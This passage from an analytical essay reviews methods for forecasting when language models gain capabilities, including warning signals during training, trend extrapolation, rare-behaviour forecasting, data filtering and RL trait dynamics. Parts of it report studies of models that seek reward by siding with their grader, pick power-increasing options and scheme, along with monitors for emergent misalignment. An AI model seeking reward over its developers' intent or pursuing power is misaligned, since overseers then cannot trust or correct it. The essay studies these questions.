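Several of his other predictions failed. On Pythia, he underestimated the lead of the previous-token head and how well a loss threshold would perform. He had earlier defined the event as reaching half of a run's own best score, but outliers broke that definition twice, so he switched to fixed thresholds. He also found no external measure of time, such as a fixed number of steps, that determined the delay between the alarm and copying.

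The failures in Howe's work on grokking, which used 466 runs, are more instructive. On one set of arithmetic tasks, no forecasting method kept false alarms to 5%, because some networks that never grokked showed stronger signs of progress than those that were about to. On handwritten digits, one monitor gave a median warning of 10,400 steps. The warning disappeared when Howe changed the training method, because the change affected the measurements that the monitor used to avoid false alarms. Another signal had a lead of 34,200 steps in early tests but failed on new runs, because it had mostly been detecting which runs he had altered.

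Howe's successes are more credible because he also reported these results. He registered his predictions by dating them in a public code repository, which is weaker than lodging them with an independent body but still lets outsiders check whether the predictions came before the results. All the forecasts for individual language-model runs concern just one ability in two-layer transformers trained on artificial languages, and earlier researchers had already worked out which component to watch.

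Larger models offer only a partial check. In all the Pythia and OLMo models that Howe examined, the previous-token head appeared at an earlier public checkpoint than copying did. In the second generation of OLMo, the head was present at 1 billion tokens and copying was not. This supports the order of events, but developers usually release only one run for each set of settings, so nobody can use these models to test whether seeds with earlier alarms also start copying earlier. The smallest Pythia model later lost much of its induction score, and a forecast of first appearance does not cover such losses.

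### Ranking runs, early warning and false alarms

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) reported lead times and false alarms together for small transformers learning modular addition. It appeared two months before Howe's paper, so Howe's statement that earlier work never scored warning signs as forecasts isn't quite true. Wang et al. track the probabilities a network gives to the right answers on 100 training examples. Their method fits a simple linear rule to how these probabilities change over a short stretch of training, and raises an alarm when the rule fits unusually badly twice in a row.

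The method had a high AUROC, about 0.93, which is the chance that a randomly chosen run that groks gets a higher alarm score than one that doesn't. But with the threshold Wang and colleagues had chosen beforehand, the alarm went off in time for four of the five runs that grokked and also in six of the 12 that didn't, so only 40% of the alarms were correct. The median lead was 1,068 steps, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426. A lower threshold caught all five runs and gave 1,774 steps of warning, but it also set off the alarm in 11 of the other 12. On a separate group of seeds, the chosen threshold caught no grokking.

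A monitor can have a very low false-alarm rate and still give no advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor that detects when models become misaligned during finetuning. It wrongly flagged only 2% of the safe checkpoints, all of them in runs that later became misaligned. In the 24 runs where the monitor raised an alarm and the model became misaligned, the alarm came before the misalignment in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The median lead was zero, so the monitor may be good at detecting misalignment as it happens, but it doesn't forecast it.

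| Signal | How well it ranks runs | Median lead | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head (Howe) | ρ = 0.977 | 975 steps | 0 of 10 blocked runs in the first language, 10 of 10 in the trap language |
| Training loss (Howe) | ρ = 0.977 | 50 steps | Not compared |
| Poor fit of a linear rule (Wang and colleagues) | AUROC ≈ 0.93 | 1,068 steps | 6 of 12 runs that didn't grok |
| Misalignment monitor (*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*) | Not compared | 0 steps | 2% of safe checkpoints |

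A signal that appears long before a capability does not by itself forecast when the capability will appear. Billa measured how many dimensions a network effectively uses to represent a task. In models from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, this number fell sharply between steps 200 and 1,000, then recovered. In every hard case, the fall came before the model learned the task, and Billa calls it the only reliable warning among the five measures tested.

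But the fall happens early on every task. The tasks Billa classes as hard take models thousands of steps to learn, so almost anything that happens in the first thousand steps would come before a model learns them. Among the hard tasks, the measure did no better than chance at predicting which one a model would learn first. The longest lead was about 49,000 steps, for a logical deduction task in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The same fall and recovery occurred in the 410-million-parameter model, which never got above 28% on the task and ended at 4%. Billa's experiments include almost no other cases of a task that a model never learned, so they can't show how often the signal would be wrong.

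The timing of some signals seems to track the timing of the capability. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), a measure of the shape of the loss around the current parameters rose before grokking at every learning rate tested. Across 11 runs, the time of the rise and the time of grokking followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.18 (R² = 0.99). If the exponent were 1, the two times would be proportional, as in Howe's rule. Since it was higher, the lead time may be a different fraction of the time to grokking in slow runs than in fast ones. All 11 runs grokked, so they can't be used to estimate how often the signal gives a false alarm.

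### Do models learn tasks in the same order?

Howe's alarm works only for an ability whose circuit someone has already studied. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues propose a more general "implicit curriculum hypothesis", that models learn skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the combinations built from them. This goes further than Michaud's theory of quanta, in which the order depends only on how often each skill is useful.

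Researchers wrote 91 tasks: 53 simple ones, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 that combined simpler steps, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested about 20 checkpoints from each of ten public models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when each model first passed 80% accuracy on each task. The order in which models reached this threshold was similar, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.81 across all 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Models usually learned copying first, then changes of case, word endings, translation and finally harder tasks such as arithmetic with several steps.

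The agreement depends heavily on using a fixed accuracy threshold. Across 36 pairs, the average correlation was 0.86 with a threshold of 50% accuracy, but only 0.53 when Liu and colleagues used half of each model's own best score. For one pair, it fell from 0.72 to 0.09. They reasonably prefer the fixed threshold, because a weak model whose best score is 10% would otherwise count as having learned the task at 5%. But a fixed threshold also mixes timing with difficulty. If two models find the same tasks hard, both will reach 80% on them late or never, even if they start improving at quite different times. Tasks that a model never learned all tie for last place in its order, so some of the agreement reflects which tasks models fail to learn.

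Liu and colleagues show that the agreement is far better than chance, but a forecaster would also want to know whether the order from an earlier model predicts better than a sensible guess about difficulty. Most people would guess, for example, that a model learns to copy a word before it learns three-step arithmetic.

The order of simple and combined tasks was less consistent. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task came no earlier than either of its parts. If the order were random and there were no ties, it would come last about a third of the time, so the tendency is real. The combined task came before one part in 19 cases and before both in three, all of which involved finding a first letter. This may be partly because the simple version gave the model a sentence and the combined ones gave it a single word, which would make the part harder than the whole. Still, the exceptions make it risky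 to infer from a model's failure on one part that it can't do the combined task.

Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a combined task would develop over training without using the model's scores on that task. They represented each task by the model's average internal activations when it answers correctly. Tasks with similar activations tended to have similar learning curves, so they estimated the missing curve from the others:

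$$\hat a_c(t) = k_c^{\top}\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\,y_t$$

Here y_t lists the model's accuracy on the other tasks at step t, K holds the similarities between those tasks, k_c holds their similarities to the missing task c, and λ is a constant that limits overfitting. Each model's average R² on 26 combined tasks was between 0.68 and 0.84.

These predictions estimate accuracy on an untested task at steps where the other tasks have already been tested. To estimate accuracy at step 100,000, the researchers need the other tasks' scores at that step, so they can't use the equation to forecast it from step 50,000. The method also needs activations from correct answers, so it can't be used for a task the model has never solved. Liu and colleagues left out tasks on which accuracy hardly changed, which excludes most cases where the ability never appeared.

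R² can also be high when errors are large, because it measures whether the predicted curve has the right shape. When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks to predict performance on combined tasks, R² for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error in accuracy rose from 10 percentage points to 24. A developer who wants to know whether a model has reached 80% accuracy needs the average error.

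The shared order could still be used to make a forecast. The orders in which the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo models learn tasks correlate at 0.93. A researcher could take the order from the smaller model and, before training a larger one, publish a prediction such as "after the model passes 80% on English-to-French translation, it will pass 80% on the version in capital letters within 50 billion tokens". She would also have to predict which tasks the larger model will never learn, and compare her predicted times with a baseline that copies the smaller model's schedule.

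## What prediction would add for dangerous capabilities

A forecast of a dangerous ability would matter to everyone who has to prepare for it, provided it came early enough to be useful, whereas a forecast of copying or school mathematics matters mostly to researchers. According to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), developers can predict that a larger model will have a lower loss, which encourages them to build it, but they can't predict its specific abilities and so don't know what harm it could do.

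### Thresholds and lead time

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that tie safeguards to capability thresholds. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in 2025, a model reaches the "High" level if, for instance, it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing the model, and at the "Critical" level it also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework adds early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level.

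A test on a finished model gives no warning before the model exists. This may be tolerable at a capability level like "High", because the developer can withhold the model. It is a bigger problem for a model that needs protection during development, since somebody could already have stolen or misused it by the time of the test.

A forecast's usefulness depends on how long the safeguards take to prepare. Suppose a training run lasts 100 days and the safeguards take 60. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability on the last day has to wait 60 days for safeguards, while one who gets a reliable forecast on day 30 can have them ready before training ends. An alarm like Howe's, which typically went off after 84% of the time a model took to learn copying, would go off around day 50 for an ability that appears on day 60. That leaves about ten days, which is enough to schedule extra tests but not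 to build the safeguards.

### Working through one hazard

One dangerous capability is writing a working attack on a program with an unpatched memory flaw, given the program's source code. A model counts as having this capability if it succeeds on at least half of 200 unfamiliar programs. To predict when a model will reach that threshold, researchers would have to solve a different problem under each of the four explanations.

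On the compression account, a forecaster needs to know the loss at which the ability starts. If the current model has a loss of 1.97 and she estimates the threshold at 1.92, give or take 0.05, then reaching 1.92 would take about nine times as much compute under the corrected Chinchilla equation. But her range runs from the current model to one with a few hundred times its compute, so she could not predict the date well even with a very good estimate of the threshold. The threshold would also move if the developer changed the training data.

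In Michaud's quanta theory, when a model learns a skill depends on how often the skill helps predict the training text. If it helps on one token in 100 million, and comparable skills have needed 50,000 such tokens, the model should learn it after 5 trillion tokens. If it helps on one in 10 million, 500 billion tokens should be enough. Nobody knows how to count these tokens for a skill that no model has yet. But researchers could test the theory on a harmless skill by removing nine tenths of the relevant text. If the theory is right, learning the skill should then take about ten times as much training.

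A supporter of the circuit account would look for a component that has to form before a model can write attacks, perhaps one that tracks which memory a program has already released. That component would also help a model predict ordinary code, so it might form in models that never learn to write attacks. Howe's alarm failed for this reason in his trap language, and he could fix it because he knew what else the copying circuit needed. He had learned this from models that could already copy, but when an ability is appearing for the first time, there are no such models to study.

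Researchers can check a probe for an internal model of the program's memory by running the program and recording what its memory contains, much as they could compare a probe's output with the actual board in Othello. They would still have to find out how accurate the representation must be before attacks start to work.

A real attack also takes many steps, and small gains at each step multiply, as they do in long chains of reasoning. A modest improvement in a skill that researchers have tracked for months could therefore push a model past the threshold.

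### Forecasts from the calendar

The best-known forecasts for AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks by themselves, avoid all of these questions. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, started from the date on which a model comes out. They first predicted the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one, and then converted the rating into a test score:

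$$\text{Elo} = a \cdot \text{date} + b \qquad\qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c\,\cdot\,\text{Elo} + d)}}$$

The constants a and b come from the best models at each date, and c and d from all the models with scores. To check the method, Pimpale and colleagues repeatedly fitted it to older models and used it to predict newer ones, across 38 models and six ordinary benchmarks. For the best models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to the date. Some of these predictions were for only about two months ahead, while the forecasts for agents covered most of a year.

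The paper makes separate forecasts for a simple setup and for the best published setup, because performance differs greatly between them. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in the paper's simple setup and 62.2% in the best public one.

| Test | Simple setup, January 2026 | Best setup, January 2026 | Best setup reaches 90% (95% interval) |
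|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench, a test of hacking skills | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a history of progress on these tests, lists Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, as the last milestone on SWE-Bench Verified before January 2026, so that is the model to compare with the first forecast. Anthropic had reported a score of 80.9% for it, which made the forecast of 87% about 6 points too high. Pimpale and colleagues had expected any error to be an underestimate, because their method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer before they answer. Still, a forecast of no progress beyond 62.2% would have been about 19 points too low.

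On Cybench the forecast seems to have been too low. Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the tasks, though it allowed ten attempts at each, which favors the model in this comparison. Neither this error nor the overestimate of bug fixing is much larger than the typical error in the earlier checks, but underestimating hacking skill is worse for a safety decision.

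Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research engineering, around December 2026. Their interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which was too wide for the forecast to be much help.

The evaluation organisation METR found a similar trend in the length of tasks that models can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's time horizon as how long a human expert needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. At that rate, it would have reached about 2.7 hours by February 2026. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, made that month, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours.

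Even the bottom of that interval is more than twice the extrapolated value. Kwa and colleagues had noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024, so a forecaster who gave the recent data more weight would have done better. But she could not have known from the trend alone which data to trust. The width of the interval is a separate problem, which arose because the newer model solved most of METR's tasks, leaving few hard enough to show where it would start to fail.

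Both forecasts rely only on trends. Release date is only a proxy for money, computing power and better methods. A government can use such a forecast to estimate roughly which year to prepare for. But a developer halfway through training a model needs to know whether that particular model can write attacks, and can't determine this from its release date.

### Rare behaviour after release

A finished model can also surprise its developer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that tests a model on 1,000 prompts, sees nothing wrong, and then releases it to users who send billions. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

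Their method begins by measuring a probability for each test prompt instead of recording only whether it worked. A model that refuses a request almost every time may still comply once in 10,000 attempts. If Q(n) is the level that only one prompt in n exceeds, the highest values follow

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx K\,n^{-k}$$

where K and k are positive constants. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 succeeds 0.03% of the time, and the worst in 1,000 succeeds 1.8% of the time. The left side is then about 8 and 4, so it halves with each tenfold increase in n. The worst prompt in 10,000 should succeed about 14% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 37%. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding ability used a curve of the same shape, with compute in place of the number of prompts.

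The shape of the forecast curve comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the largest of many random values. This gives the forecast a better foundation than a curve chosen because it fits the data. But the theory is about the tails of distributions and applies equally to floods, so it doesn't explain what happens inside the model.

In their main test, Jones and colleagues used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but some predictions missed badly, so the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50. Their method fits a line to the ten worst prompts in the sample. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the prompts,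 was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

These figures mostly concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. That probability takes little compute to calculate, but an attacker doesn't need that exact sentence. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient. The method correctly predicted, in 75% of cases, whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

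They tried the same approach on misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 descriptions of jobs and personalities for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option would, for example, increase its own power. The predicted probability of the worst choice was off by 5 percentage points on average. A developer would most need the forecast when no description in the test set had made the model prefer the bad option. In those cases the error rose to 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell curve.

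Jones and colleagues extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude. They drew the test prompts and later prompts from the same source, but real attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail. The method also needs the finished model, so developers can use it to get a warning before release but not before training.

### Removing the hazardous text

A developer who knows where an ability comes from may be able to prevent it, as well as predict when it will appear. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out documents that could teach a model about biological threats. The resulting models lacked the dangerous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

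This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest compression account. Two models can be about equally good at almost everything and differ in the one respect a safety team cares about, so neither general loss nor an average benchmark score would reveal the difference. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the same kind of dependence on training data for exam questions. The quanta theory explains this pattern more easily, since training does not push a network to learn knowledge that never improves its predictions.

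O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by finetuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of finetuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Snell and colleagues could not tell whether finetuning brings out an ability that a model already has or builds a new one. The filtered models' slow recovery suggests that finetuning had to teach them something they didn't know.

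Supplying the missing information in the prompt was much easier. The filtered models could use the facts when they could read them, for example through a search tool. Filtering had removed knowledge, but not the general skill of reading a document and applying it. This is a serious limit in the memory-flaw example, because a model can also learn much of what it needs for writing attacks from ordinary programming material, which no developer will remove.

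Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured the effect using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Filtering worked better as models grew, and for their largest models it was equivalent to a 7,000-fold cut in the compute used on medicine. If the same figure held for a dangerous capability that would otherwise appear at 10²⁵ operations, the filtered model would need 7·10²⁸ to acquire it. The figure may well not hold, because medicine is a broad subject and a dangerous capability may depend on a few facts.

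Filtering hazardous text out of the training data could also help people develop warning signals for dangerous capabilities. A model trained without that text provides a negative control, and Howe had to construct his controls from artificial languages. If an internal signal also appears in the filtered model, it isn't detecting the hazard.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

The four explanations concern pretraining, but developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning (RL) afterwards. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from later training alone. If so,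 any forecast based on pretraining loss would have predicted the same abilities for all of these models.

RL also shows regular trends. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its training method sustained long, log-linear improvement, meaning that multiplying effort by the same factor brought a similar gain each time. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that a single component of the change in a model's parameters accounted for over 99% of the gain in reasoning and grew almost linearly during training. This let the researchers stop training early and extrapolate the rest. The 2026 version, which covers 13 models and ten training algorithms, reports speedups of up to 2.5 times while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

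This is a forecast based on the network's internals, and it could have failed if the component had changed direction. But it predicts where a run will end up if training continues as before. It wouldn't identify an unwanted behavior that the run is about to produce unless somebody tested the extrapolated model for it.

Researchers have begun to study which habits RL strengthens. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The work comes from Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and also involved researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The team wants to replace the verbal arguments that dominate the subject with measurements, and reports checking the framework on several RL pipelines.

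A related theory shows how such a calculation can work. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the simplest case, where attempts carry over to the next round in proportion to their reward, it gives

$$\text{change in the trait's frequency} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{reward},\ \text{trait})}{\text{average reward}}$$

Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 20% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the others 50%. The covariance between this trait and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016, and the average reward is 0.52. Dividing the covariance by the average reward gives a rise of about 3 percentage points in the trait's frequency, to 23%. The trait spreads because it tends to occur in attempts that do well, even if nobody rewards the trait itself.

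*Trait Hitchhiking* tested this first on a toy model with a fixed list of actions. The trait became more common when its correlation with reward was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both curves. If no action showed the trait, its frequency stayed at zero. This is a serious limitation for anyone worried about new abilities, because the equation describes how an existing trait spreads but can't predict when a missing one will appear. The simple version above also leaves out that, in a real network, training on some attempts changes how the model behaves on tasks it hasn't tried.

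A researcher who measures the covariance at every training step can explain afterwards why a trait rose, or predict how it will change in the next step. To predict the whole run, she also needs to know how the covariance will change as the model learns.

The framework of van der Weij and colleagues leads to a prediction about whole training runs. With equal compute, more varied training should favour strategies that work across many tasks, including trying to please the grader. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still win if training was varied enough, and the boundary between winning and losing was roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. The prediction is risky, because one could equally expect varied training to teach a model what its developers really want. Showing that the framework's equations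 track traits correctly doesn't confirm this prediction. A direct test would be to publish the expected ranking, then train copies of one model on different numbers of tasks with equal compute.

Evidence on reward-seeking in large models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, hypothesised that RL is its main cause and examined four checkpoints from a single o3 training run without safety training. The researchers taught each checkpoint that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader. The hypothesis could have failed, but it wasn't very bold, because earlier work had found that the model reasoned more and more about its grader over the same run.

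vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after RL, and the effect did not appear. A theory of RL should be able to explain why the two models differ. An explanation that mentions the variety of o3's training would fit both results, but only after the fact, so it would have to name the next model that will show the effect.

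### Is frequent testing enough?

A developer might reasonably rely on testing instead of theory. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a safety buffer so that a test result would trigger a response before a model reached the ability the company feared. Testing works whether the ability came from pretraining, RL or better tools, and nobody has to guess which circuit produces it. If a result is alarming, the developer can stop until the safeguards are ready.

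The record of forecasting so far strengthens this case. Warning signs inside the model have been reliable mainly for predicting copying in small transformers, and several also appeared in runs where the capability never did. A falsely reassuring forecast could be worse than none if it leads a developer to test less often. None of the methods described here is reliable enough to replace a test.

Apollo Research had specialised in testing models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that their developers don't share. It has now made these tests its second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do" (*Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares analysing finished models to an autopsy and argues that studying training would let developers intervene earlier. Earlier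 intervention is a good reason for studying training, but it doesn't show that the research will succeed.

In practice, a test can understate what a model can do, because it measures only what the testers managed to get out of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 33% to 62.2% through changes to the surrounding software alone. A buffer has to cover such improvements after release as well as gains from further training.

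Choosing the buffer also requires a forecast. A developer who tests after every fourfold increase in compute assumes that no ability will go from harmless to dangerous between tests. That assumption would have roughly held for GPT-3's three-digit addition, where the score rose from 8% to 80% over a 13-fold increase in model size. But in the small Pythia models, copying went from almost nothing to nearly complete while the amount of training only doubled.
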